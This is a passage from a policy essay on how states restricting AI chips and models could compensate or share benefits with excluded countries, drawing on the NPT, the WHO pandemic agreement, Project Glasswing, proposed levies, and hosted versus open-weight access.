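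M has some bargaining power. The restricting state needs M's customs officers to catch smugglers, and M can buy Chinese chips or use published Chinese models if American ones become too hard to get. As Chinese chips and models improve, American restrictions will protect less without M's help, and paying for that help will look more attractive. M would have to use this power carefully, because a threat to let smugglers through would be the kind of demand Nozick thought deserved no payment.

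Countries like the Democratic Republic of the Congo have much less to bargain with, although their moral claim is among the strongest. They might still get paid, as other countries with little leverage were under the ozone treaty. India and China had the power to demand a fund, and its rules then covered every developing country that qualified. According to the Multilateral Fund, about $350 million of its spending, or 9 per cent of the amount it classifies by country size, has gone to countries that used very little of the chemicals the treaty controls. Few of them could have obtained that money alone. The Congo will probably get nothing if Malaysia, Brazil and Indonesia each negotiate a separate deal with Washington, but it could benefit if they insist on a common formula.

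## Sharing benefits as a condition of legitimate restriction

*Benefit-sharing* gives others a continuing part of what a technology yields, whether or not they have lost anything. The ozone fund covered part of what factories lost by giving up CFCs, but it didn't give Algeria a share of what chemical companies earned from the substitutes. Some writers on AI think powerful states need to share benefits this way before they can expect other countries to respect their restrictions.

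Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Residents don't have to show that drilling harmed them, as they would for compensation, or that they are poor, as they might for aid.

| | Compensation | Aid | Benefit-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for paying | A restriction caused a loss | People are in need | A technology produces gains, and others have a claim to part of them |
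| Amount | The size of the loss | What the need requires | A share of the gains |
| Ends when | The payer has made up the loss | The need is over | The gains stop, or the claim to them lapses |

The Democratic Republic of the Congo would get little compensation for a chip restriction, but it could claim a share of the gains from AI like any other country. If AI profits doubled, a restricted country's share would double too. Its compensation would grow only if the restriction also cost it more.

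A restricting state can easily present one of these as another. Suppose it blocks 10,000 chips that M would have bought, then lets M buy 2,000 of them and calls this sharing. This reduces M's loss but gives M no share in anyone's gains.

### The right to make rules for others

Legitimacy here means the right to rule, as defined in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006). This right has two parts. The people who run a legitimate institution are morally justified in making rules and penalising those who break them. The people subject to the rules also have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, that doesn't depend on liking each rule. A club member who agreed to the rules has such a reason even if she thinks the rule about guests is silly.

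Legitimacy requires less than justice does. People disagree about what is just, so if they supported only fully just institutions, they would have hardly any, and they would lose the means of making the world fairer. Buchanan and Keohane propose a lower standard:

- *Consent*: democratic states that respect rights continue to accept the institution.
- *Minimal moral acceptability*: it doesn't persist in violating basic human rights.
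- *Comparative benefit*: it provides something valuable, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- *Integrity*: its conduct matches its stated aims and procedures.
- *Openness to challenge*: outsiders can get the information they need to judge it, and can contest whom it answers to.

They wrote this for bodies that states set up by agreement, such as the World Trade Organization. A single state that makes rules for others starts with a weaker claim to legitimacy.

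The November 2026 chip rule does badly on consent, because it applied to Malaysia from the day of publication. It also does badly on integrity if exempting American companies does nothing to keep out barred customers. For openness, Buchanan and Keohane suggest borrowing the practice of inviting comments on rules. Malaysia can comment on this rule, but it has already taken effect, and the comments go only to the bureau that issued it.

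Besides stopping exports at their own ports, American officials want Malaysian customs officers to catch smugglers and data-centre owners in Johor to turn away Chinese customers. They need this kind of standing because they are asking for help abroad. A state that only stopped exports at its own ports would hardly need it. American officials can threaten penalties, but Buchanan and Keohane expect support to last longer when people have moral reasons for it as well as fear or self-interest.

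### From having no say to having a share

The argument for benefit-sharing runs as follows:

1. The restriction binds people who had no say in it.
2. It can claim their respect only if it serves them too.
3. Safety alone may not serve them well enough if others keep the technology's gains.
4. Those who gain from the technology must therefore share the gains.

The first premise is true of most excluded countries. The second is close to Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of comparative benefit, but it concerns what an institution provides to each group it binds, whereas their requirement concerns what it provides overall. The restriction in the original example doesn't serve Country M, which gains $200 million a year in safety and loses $1 billion.

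A comparison with weapons supports the third premise. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that a country giving up missiles can spend the savings on housing or schools. A country giving up frontier AI, however, also gives up medical discoveries and economic growth, which can be a large loss.

Whether the safety benefit alone outweighs the restriction's cost to M depends on how great the danger is. Suppose people in M would pay $1 for each one-in-a-million cut in their yearly risk of death. The $200 million is then $4 per person, the value of a four-in-a-million cut. The restriction costs $20 per person, so M would gain from safety alone if the restriction cut the risk by more than 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000. Someone who believes that AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody in a given year, and that the restriction removes a hundredth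 of that chance, would estimate the cut at 1 in 10,000. On those beliefs, M gains five times what it loses, even if no benefits are shared.

M could still complain that the restricting state has gained far more. Buchanan and Keohane accept that an institution can be unfair and still be legitimate, but they don't settle how unfair it can be before it loses legitimacy. So two people who agree about the danger and M's losses can still disagree about the third premise.

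The premises also don't fully support the conclusion, because the restricting state could instead make the restriction serve M by paying full compensation. The best reason to prefer a share of the benefits is that it is easier to calculate. After ten years, nobody will know what M's economy would have looked like with free access to chips, but AI companies' revenue will be in their accounts.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

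People who connect sharing with legitimacy may be making any of three claims. The strongest is that sharing is *sufficient*, so a state that shares enough may restrict whatever it likes. That can't be right, because a colonial government didn't gain the right to govern by building good hospitals. If a state banned chip sales to Brazil for no reason and then sent Brazil money, Brazilians would have a reason to take the money but no reason to help enforce the ban.

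The claim that sharing is *necessary* is more plausible, but emergencies count against it. If a government finds that a model is helping someone build a pathogen, people everywhere have good reason to respect an order shutting it down, even though nobody has shared any benefits. Buchanan and Keohane allow for such cases by holding that an institution that fails one or two of their criteria can still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, doing without it would be "sufficiently grim", and it has the means and the will to correct the failure. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, likewise thinks that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even without democracy or a fair agreement behind them.

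The remaining claim is that sharing benefits *helps* make a restriction legitimate, which fits Buchanan and Keohane's view that legitimacy comes in degrees. How much it helps depends on how long the restriction lasts and how much it withholds. Sharing hardly matters for a two-week shutdown. But I think it is close to necessary for a permanent limit on a technology that transforms medicine and industry, because a state that has had ten years to arrange sharing can't use an emergency as its reason for not doing so.

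Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", their term for giving someone a duty just because they have the resources and nobody else is acting. Being able to share its gains from AI doesn't oblige the United States to do so. The argument from legitimacy avoids this mistake because it bases the duty on what the restricting state does to others. For the same reason, it can't show that a state that imposes no restrictions owes anyone a share.

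### Can benefits create authority?

John Simmons, who doubts that unrequested benefits create debts, also doubts that they create authority. In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), he distinguishes showing that an institution is good to have from showing that it has rights over a particular person. A company can serve its customers well without gaining any right to bill people who never became customers. For Simmons, such rights come from consent. On this view, a restricting state that sent M a billion dollars a year would be generous but would gain no authority over M by doing so.

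Buchanan and Keohane reply that this demands too much of international bodies, which don't claim the full authority of a state. In their view, M needs only a good reason to cooperate or not to interfere, rather than a duty to obey, and benefits can help provide that reason. But if the restricting state threatens M with penalties, as the November rule does, it demands more than cooperation, and Simmons's objection becomes harder to answer.

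Sharing benefits could also help obtain the consent that Simmons requires, if M's government signed an agreement accepting limits on chips in return for a share of the benefits. The agreement would count as consent only if M were reasonably free to refuse. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that weak states join the World Trade Organization voluntarily, given what they would lose by staying out. Anwar Ibrahim's remark that Malaysia had "no other choice" raises the same doubt about any agreement Malaysia signs with Washington.

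### Leverage and silence

A government that can withdraw the benefits it shares has power over the recipient. Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, describes foreign demand for American chips and models as "a source of leverage" over countries that might side with either great power. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) warns that a state that promises benefits and then withdraws them can leave the recipient more dependent than if it had promised nothing. Conditions on the benefits can do similar damage, for example if M must use only the provider's cloud services or may not develop competing models.

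When the United States froze foreign aid in January 2025, clinics that relied on it closed within days. A hospital in M that replaced its own software with a free American model would be in similar danger if the United States withdrew the model.

Sharing benefits can also silence objections to a restriction, because M's government might take the money and stop complaining on behalf of the companies and patients who bear the losses. A restricting state might prefer this, since paying M's government costs less than improving the rule.

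Both dangers are reasons to take the money out of the restricting state's control, not to abandon sharing. The state could pay several years' contributions in advance into a fund where recipients have half the votes, as they do in the ozone fund. If the terms were published, M's hospitals could see what their government had agreed to. But the more securely M controls its share, the less influence the restricting state gains, and influence is one of the main reasons it might agree to share.

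### A share or a say

Some excluded countries might prefer a voice in the decision to a share of the proceeds. If M had helped write the rule, it could have proposed chip tracking from the start and avoided losing $600 million a year. Others could also easily cut M's share if M had no influence over it.

Money may buy no influence if the institution is accountable to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which has long been accountable to its largest donors. A restricting state's officials are accountable to its own voters, who have little reason to care about hospitals in M.

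A country that gets a say in a restriction but no share of the benefits can still bear heavy costs. Critics of Europe's carbon border charge got three years of dialogues while the charge took effect. M might win every argument in a consultation and still lose $1 billion a year. The case for giving M a say is strongest while countries are still choosing the rule. Once they have settled on one that is careful but expensive, M needs the money more than a say.

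### Nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb

The largest bargain of this kind is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members, now more than 180, promised never to acquire any. In return, Article IV of the treaty, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), lets all members take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. Members that are able to must also help develop its peaceful uses, with due consideration for poorer regions.

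The United Arab Emirates has benefited from such a bargain. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, both of which can produce material for bombs. South Korean companies then led construction of four reactors, which now generate about a quarter of the country's electricity. But the Emirates paid for the reactors. For countries that can afford reactors, Article IV has mostly meant permission to buy them, and a chip restriction takes away the equivalent permission to buy chips.

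Poorer countries get help mainly from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the early 2020s its fund for technical cooperation aimed to raise about €90 million a year for some 150 countries and territories, or roughly €600,000 each. Modest projects can still achieve a lot. In the 1990s the agency helped rid Zanzibar's main island of tsetse flies, which spread disease among cattle, by releasing males sterilised with radiation. Yet when the agency started a cancer programme in 2022, more than twenty African countries had no radiotherapy machine.

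In the *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, calls Article IV part of a "grand bargain" and complains that others haven't kept it. The movement objects to "non inclusive" export control regimes that hold back equipment for peaceful use, and it wants money for IAEA projects that have none. It also fears that suppliers will use safety and security as a pretext for denying technology.

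The main such regime is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 members agree on what to export and on what conditions. Supplier countries founded it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The suppliers can point out that Article IV protects only peaceful uses and that enrichment plants can also produce material for weapons. That defence became harder to accept in 2008, when the group exempted India, which had never joined the treaty, from its usual conditions. Countries that had kept their treaty commitments saw India get special treatment without making those commitments. Malaysia could make a similar complaint about the American rule that opened a path for China to buy the H200.

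In May 2026 the treaty's review conference became the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The final obstacle was a sentence about Iran that the United States insisted on and Iran rejected, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). In *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, Sethi and Samudra (2026) see a deeper cause in a "growing imbalance in the bargain", mainly because the nuclear-armed members wouldn't properly reaffirm their promises to disarm. In November, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) found members still divided over peaceful uses as well as disarmament.

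Even so, members reaffirmed their support for the treaty at the conference, and only North Korea has announced that it was leaving, so an unfair bargain can evidently last a long time. But the complaints about disarmament suggest that sharing a technology's peaceful uses doesn't make up for a lack of restraint by the states that keep the dangerous ones. A state that shared AI's benefits while its own developers built whatever they liked could expect the same complaint. It would also lack an advantage the nuclear powers have, which is that the other members of the NPT signed the treaty and may leave it on three months' notice.

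### Virus samples in return for vaccines

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO. It had learned that an Australian company was making a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and expected that few Indonesians would be able to afford it. Four years later, governments agreed on a framework under which manufacturers that use shared flu samples promise part of their pandemic vaccines to the WHO.

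The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which according to the WHO governments adopted on 20 May 2025, extends this exchange to other pathogens. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic. They would donate at least 10 per cent of production, and the WHO could buy the rest of the 20 per cent at affordable prices. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries have nearly half the world's people, so 20 per cent falls well short of an equal share. But by the end of 2021, a year after Covid-19 vaccination began, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

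The agreement provides for sharing benefits, not for compensating losses. If it had been in force when South Africa reported Omicron, the country could have hoped for vaccines but would still have received nothing for its cancelled bookings.

None of it applies yet. Governments left the details of the exchange to an annex, and countries can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex. They missed their first deadline for adopting it, the World Health Assembly of May 2026. In September, negotiators still disagreed about which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). The same month, one of the agreement's architects warned about the delays (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026).

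After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The new target is the May 2027 assembly, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026 and has rejected the agreement.

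Indonesia could start this process because it had something vaccine makers needed. Malaysia's nearest equivalent is information about smuggled chips, which it could exchange for computing time. Even if negotiators meet the new deadline, they will have needed two years after the agreement's adoption to settle its details. This suggests that Malaysia should settle the details of its own exchange before it hands anything over.

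### Proposals to share the gains from AI

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, is the best-known proposal to combine AI restrictions with benefit sharing. Member states would commit to regulating their own frontier developers, sharing the benefits of safe systems, and denying chips and large amounts of cloud computing to countries that stay out. O'Keefe includes sharing partly to "legitimize" the arrangement and partly to compensate members for its burdens. The states with the most to gain from AI would have to contribute.

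He thinks recipients should be "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to share, and should help design the package from the beginning. He also admits that nobody yet knows what a fair scheme would look like. It would have to be generous enough to attract members, but a country shouldn't be able to collect shared chips or model weights and then leave.

The third commitment creates a difficulty for the first two. Because the founders control the supply of chips, a country that refuses to join loses access to chips it could have bought in a free market. If it joins mainly to regain that access, its membership is weak evidence that it finds the rules fair.

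Dennis and colleagues distinguish three motives for sharing: to spread economic growth, to help countries shape their own technology, and to serve the sharing state's foreign policy. The foreign-policy motive is most closely tied to restrictions, since a state could make access to AI depend on accepting safety rules or helping to enforce export controls. It may also be the most likely to produce funding. But a state that shares benefits for diplomatic reasons can withdraw them when its diplomatic aims change, which defeats the purpose of helping the recipient become independent. Dennis and colleagues therefore want poorer countries to take part in wider decisions about AI, not just in talks about benefits.

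Other proposals would spread the benefits less widely. *Article VI AI chip production monitoring*, part of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty on AI, would generally approve chip sales to members and forbid sales to everyone else. It treats chipmaking equipment more cautiously, because a country could join, build its own industry and leave. Goldstein and Salib would have the United States and China jointly run the world's best AI laboratory and split the computing power for using its models roughly equally. This might end their race, but other countries, such as Malaysia and the Congo, would have no claim on the results.

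Scholars have discussed "Chips for Peace", among them Dennis and colleagues and a contributor to the Harvard JOLT Digest, a law journal's online section. No government appears to have adopted it. In 2024 the United States announced a partnership that pledged $100 million for AI skills and access in developing countries. The pledge had no formal connection to the Diffusion Rule's caps, and divided among the roughly 120 countries the rule would have capped, it comes to less than $1 million each. American chip rules since then have resembled O'Keefe's third commitment, to stop nonmembers from undercutting the agreement, without his second, to share the benefits of AI.

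China made its own offer in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization whose aims include sharing technology, according to NIPP, an American defence policy think tank. O'Keefe had expected that any American-led package would have to compete with Chinese offers that came with fewer conditions. If it does, Malaysia and Brazil can compare terms, and the United States will have a reason to share benefits whether or not anyone accepts that legitimacy requires it.

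## What can be shared without undoing the restriction

Giving Country M the chips or models that a restriction denies it would fully compensate it for its loss, but would also end the restriction. A state that wants to keep the restriction has to offer something else that is useful to M's hospitals and banks but much less useful to a smuggler or a weapons laboratory.

One option is to share what a dangerous model produces but withhold the model itself. A bank in M doesn't need a model that finds software flaws if a trusted security team runs one on the bank's code and sends back the repairs. But the bank has to show its code to foreigners, and anyone who stole the list of flaws could rob it. This approach also doesn't help a company in M that wants to build models itself.

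### Six substitutes

| What others share | Loss it repairs | Risk it brings back | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Lost income, higher prices | Little, unless it pays for smuggled chips or a frontier programme | Future payments only |
| Hosted access to models | Lost use of a model | Users get round the safeguards, or rivals copy the model's abilities | Yes, overnight |
| Rented computing time under monitoring | Lost computing power | Customers hide what they run or resell their time | Yes, overnight |
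| Open-weight models below the danger line | Lost use of a model, even offline | Anyone can remove the safeguards, and the line may be in the wrong place | No |
| Defensive tools | Weaker security | A tool that finds flaws can also help attackers | A hosted scanner yes, a repaired program no |
| Training and local institutions | Lost skills | Small, though attackers can use some of the same skills | Future funding only |

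Money is the most flexible thing to share, since M can spend it on whatever it has lost most, but it can't buy what nobody is allowed to sell. Hosted access is of little use to people who can't afford it. Dennis and colleagues calculate that a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries in January 2025. A company could charge less in those countries, as streaming services do, but customers elsewhere might then pretend to live there.

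Monitoring makes rented computing time safer to share. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify what customers run, to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. Training a frontier model keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, while a hospital that reads scans needs a few chips at irregular times. A cloud company can often tell the two apart without seeing any patient's data. A training job is harder to spot if the customer splits it among many accounts.

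Monitored computing also gives buyers an alternative to smugglers. Gomes cites one network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. He expects that subsidised monitored computing would keep more customers visible to auditors, although determined evaders would still leave. Gomes would go further and let model weights circulate, with the checks built into the chips, but this would not affect the millions of chips already in use.

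*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about eight months. If that continues, a capability that a state withholds in January will be free to download around September, so M's loss from any one withheld model is short-lived. But a country that is always eight months behind can keep losing customers to countries that aren't.

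### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has made the largest attempt so far to share a dangerous model's benefits with only some people. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and said it wouldn't release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the founding partners. Anthropic offered the partners $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

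Access to Mythos was limited to a small group, but Just Security reports that at least one other group got in without permission through one of Anthropic's suppliers. It also reports that the US government resisted a plan to give another 70 organisations access.

Anthropic expanded the programme on 2 June. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries would get the model once they met Anthropic's security requirements. Many of the new organisations supplied power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

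Choosing partners by the number of people they protect does the most good per partner, but it favours companies whose software runs all over the world. Country M has 50 million people, so its national power company would rank low even if an attack on it could black out the whole country.

Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a press report that names fourteen of the countries: Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland and seven members of the European Union. None is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia, though the list is incomplete. Even the listed countries may have little access. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that only a few Indian organisations have access.

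Attackers aren't bound by that list. Anthropic expected other developers to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced defensive tools, and its 200 or so partners are at most about one in a thousand of them. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their security.

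Excluded countries still get part of the benefit. When Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw, a clinic in Kinshasa can install the update too. But the clinic gets no such repairs for software that only its own government uses, such as a national patient register, because nobody has scanned it for flaws. If the clinic installs updates slowly, it may be in more danger than before, since attackers can study an update to learn which flaw it repairs.

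The clinic needs more than access to Mythos. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that hospitals and utilities need staff who can test a repair without stopping essential equipment, and tools made for that equipment. An American health research agency is spending more than $40 million on automatic repair tools for hospitals, and its teams test them on digital copies of hospital systems. Finished tools like these would probably be safer to give away than a model that can look for flaws in anything. Ee and Kraprayoon also propose sending engineers to install such tools, including in allied countries, but clinics in non-allied countries need those engineers at least as much.

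The programme's foreign members also learned how weak their position was. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access to Mythos Preview when the US government cut off foreigners in June, while some early users, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept it.

### Why security losses may come first

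One reason to put security losses ahead of a data-centre owner's lost income is that money can replace the income but cannot bring back a patient who dies because attackers shut down a hospital.

The developers who withhold the defence also helped to create the attack. Before Mythos, a bank in M faced human hackers, who were scarce and expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British tests in which a full AI attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65. If frontier models make it cheaper to attack the bank while the bank can't have the matching defence, the restriction has moved part of the danger onto M, which is hard to defend as a measure for everybody's safety.

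Insecure computers in M also threaten people elsewhere. In 2017 a self-copying program disrupted hospitals across England as it spread to more than 200,000 computers around the world. The restricting state therefore has a selfish reason to pay for M's defences, but no such reason to compensate a Malaysian company for lost profits.

The sums can be modest. Suppose a restriction raises the yearly chance of a major attack on M's hospitals from 4 to 6 per cent, and such an attack would do $2 billion of damage. The added risk costs M

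(0.06 − 0.04) × $2 billion = $40 million a year,

or 4 per cent of its $1 billion loss. If $10 million a year of tools and engineers removed the added risk, that would be a far better use of the money than waiting for an attack and paying for the damage.

There are two good objections to giving security priority. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most successful attacks still exploit old software, default passwords and other basic failings that a country can fix without a frontier model. So a restriction causes only a small part of most countries' insecurity. They also think that, for small economies that sell digital services, falling behind competitors may matter as much as weaker defences. Lost income can also lead to deaths if it would have paid for clinics. I would still repair security first, because it is cheap and benefits the restricting state, but a state that did only this would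 leave most of M's loss unrepaired.

### Pledges, payments and sales

Governments and companies have offered many things they call sharing AI, and these offers are easy to confuse. In the table, the sums for governments come from the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, and from Dennis and colleagues. The sums for Glasswing come from Just Security.

| Offer | Sum | What it is |
|---|---|---|
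| UN Global Fund for AI, 2026 | $3 billion | A call for voluntary contributions |
| US-led partnership, 2024 | $100 million | A pledge for skills and access in developing countries |
| Britain, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and African partners, 2023 | £80 million | A commitment to AI programmes in Africa |
| US Export-Import Bank, 2020 to 2023 | Nearly $8 million | Finance for buying American AI |
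| Project Glasswing credits, 2026 | $100 million | Free use of the giver's own product |
| Project Glasswing donations, 2026 | $4 million | Money for open-source security groups |

The largest and least certain sum is the $3 billion fund that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. It would pay for skills, data and affordable computing, so that every country had a minimum ability to use AI. If governments filled the fund and divided it equally among the roughly 120 countries that the Diffusion Rule would have capped, each would get a single payment of $25 million, which is as much as Country M loses in nine days.

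The summit produced mostly documents rather than funding. By March, 92 countries had signed its declaration, which takes note of a charter on access to basic AI resources and a platform for copying successful projects. Frontier companies committed to sharing data on how people use AI and to testing models in more languages. These commitments could be useful in Jakarta or Nairobi, but they don't give anyone access to a model.

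The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026, has a mandate to discuss cooperation and exchange good practice. It can't tax or pay anyone, so countries would have to negotiate a fund elsewhere even if the meeting succeeded. A new UN scientific panel may be more useful to M. Its forty members, whom the General Assembly approved in February, are to assess AI's risks and benefits. They could supply the independent estimate of danger that M and the restricting state would need to divide the costs fairly.

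The American AI Exports Program is in the same category as the Export-Import Bank's loans. President Trump created it by executive order in July 2025 to sell foreign buyers packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and software, with government finance to help them pay. A hospital in Brazil may welcome a package it couldn't otherwise have financed. But the hospital still has to pay for the package, and the sale also benefits American companies, so the price should not be counted as compensation.

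China has mainly offered training. In 2024 it promised to hold ten AI courses for developing countries by the end of 2025. Its wider plans include infrastructure and access to Chinese products, which are partly a way to promote sales. Chinese companies' open models are probably the most valuable thing China has delivered. The companies have commercial reasons for publishing them, but a clinic in Kenya can download a copy and keep it for free.

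The Glasswing credits are a real gift, though they cost Anthropic less than $100 million if it valued them at the price it charges paying customers. They went largely to companies such as Apple and Microsoft, which could have paid. Choosing those companies made sense for repairing widely used software quickly, but they would be close to the worst choice if the aim were to help those who lose from restrictions.

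### Levies and who would end up paying

A fund that depends on voluntary yearly contributions will probably stay small. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. A levy would provide steadier funding, but the company that sends the money to the tax office doesn't always bear the cost.

*A tax on AI use*, like the one Irwin and colleagues propose, is charged on tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write and that companies bill for. If M collected $50 million and AI companies recovered 60 per cent of it by raising prices, M's users would pay $30 million. Irwin and colleagues warn that people who can barely afford AI may stop using it. If the restricting state taxed its own users instead and sent M the money, M's patients would pay nothing, but M can't force it to do that.

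The tax is also hard to enforce. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies check token counts from outside. If that failed, the government would charge a typical rate for the model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the developer's systems. They concede that nobody has yet solved the first two steps, so a tax today would require intrusive inspections, which a small country can hardly impose on an American company. A business that runs an open model on its own machines would be even harder to tax. The United States might also retaliate with tariffs, as it threatened to do over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues therefore suggest that countries act in groups.

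One alternative is a tax on computation. It is easier to audit, but a developer that halves the computation behind an answer also halves its tax, even though the answer is worth just as much. For compensation, it matters which computation a government taxes. A tax on large training runs would fall close to the source of the danger, as the polluter-pays principle requires, while a tax on tokens tracks the gains from using AI.

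*A levy on chip sales* could raise a lot from very little. Epoch AI's estimates of chip smuggling imply that the world had the equivalent of about 16.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. If 60 per cent of that was a year's sales, then

$100 × 0.6 × 16.5 million ≈ $1 billion a year,

which would cover M's whole loss at a cost of a third of one per cent on a $30,000 chip. Who bears the $100 depends on the market. If Nvidia already charges as much as buyers will pay, the levy comes out of its profit. If it charges less and keeps a waiting list, it can pass the levy on, including to buyers in M unless the law exempts them. The restricting state may also prefer to keep the money. When President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, he said that the United States would take 25 per cent of the proceeds.

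Licence fees would be the worst way to fund compensation, because the applicants are mostly the excluded buyers and their suppliers. A Thai university, for example, would be paying for its own compensation. American law also forbids fees for export licence applications, so Congress would have to change the law. A charge on companies that are exempt from licensing would be fairer, since they gain from the delays their competitors face.

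Developers could also promise to give away part of any enormous profits, an idea known as the *windfall clause*. Their shareholders would bear the cost. Such a promise is easy to make because the profits are distant, but for the same reason it doesn't help a hospital that loses access to a model this year. The promise may also not last. OpenAI capped its investors' returns on a similar principle, then dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

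### Access that someone else can end

Hosted access is still a benefit if the supplier can withdraw it, as a rented house is a benefit to a tenant. How much it is worth depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose a hosted model saves a hospital group in M $2 million a year, and losing it without warning would cost $5 million. If *p* is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, the group can expect to gain

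2 − 5*p* million dollars a year,

so it comes out ahead unless the chance is above 40 per cent. Now suppose it also keeps an open model ready on its own machines, which costs $300,000 a year and reduces the damage from a cut-off to $1 million. Its expected gain is then

2 − 0.3 − *p* = 1.7 − *p* million dollars a year,

which is better than relying on the hosted model alone if the chance of a cut-off is above 7.5 per cent. The calculation leaves out what M's government might concede in some other dispute because it fears a cut-off, and that is a reason to pay for the second model even when the risk looks smaller.

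Woodward and Rogoyski similarly recommend that organisations use two independent suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, and keep the weights of an open model in their own country. They stress storing the weights because a government can block a download site as easily as a hosted service. In July 2026 the US was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open models, and China could stop its companies from publishing new ones, but neither decision would erase a copy that M already had.

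A *guaranteed-access contract* between a hospital and a developer wouldn't have helped in June, because the developer had to obey its government. The guarantee has to come from the state that can order the cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments negotiate published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand and remedies afterwards, much as they do for energy supplies. Some countries can offer concessions in return for such terms. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. But Chatham House doubts that siding with a great power guarantees access to the best models in a crisis, and the Congo has little to trade for a guarantee.

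No state will promise never to cut off a model that turns out to be helping someone build a weapon, but a state could promise to pay those who lose access if it does. The restricting state might deposit $5 million for the hospital group with a neutral bank, and the group would collect it after any cut-off with less than ninety days' notice. The state could still act in an emergency, and the group wouldn't have to sue a foreign government to get the money.

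*Pooled regional computing* protects countries if a hosted service stops, because chips in the region keep working. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a national system for running models at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is far less than the cost of training a frontier model, but more than many poor countries can afford alone. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so a pool of 1,000 H100s could run several copies at once. At $30,000 per chip, ten countries sharing the pool would each pay $3 million, plus the cost of buildings, power and staff.

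Members of the pool would still depend on other countries. They would need export permission to replace worn-out chips, and the host country could cut off the others. Members could reduce the risk of being cut off by the host by dividing the machines between two countries and agreeing in advance who gets computing time in an emergency. They could also monitor the pool themselves and show the restricting state the results. A pool of 1,000 chips would be about a hundredth the size of what Woodward and Rogoyski describe as a standard frontier cluster, so it could keep hospitals and banks running through a cut-off without giving anyone a realistic chance of training a frontier model.
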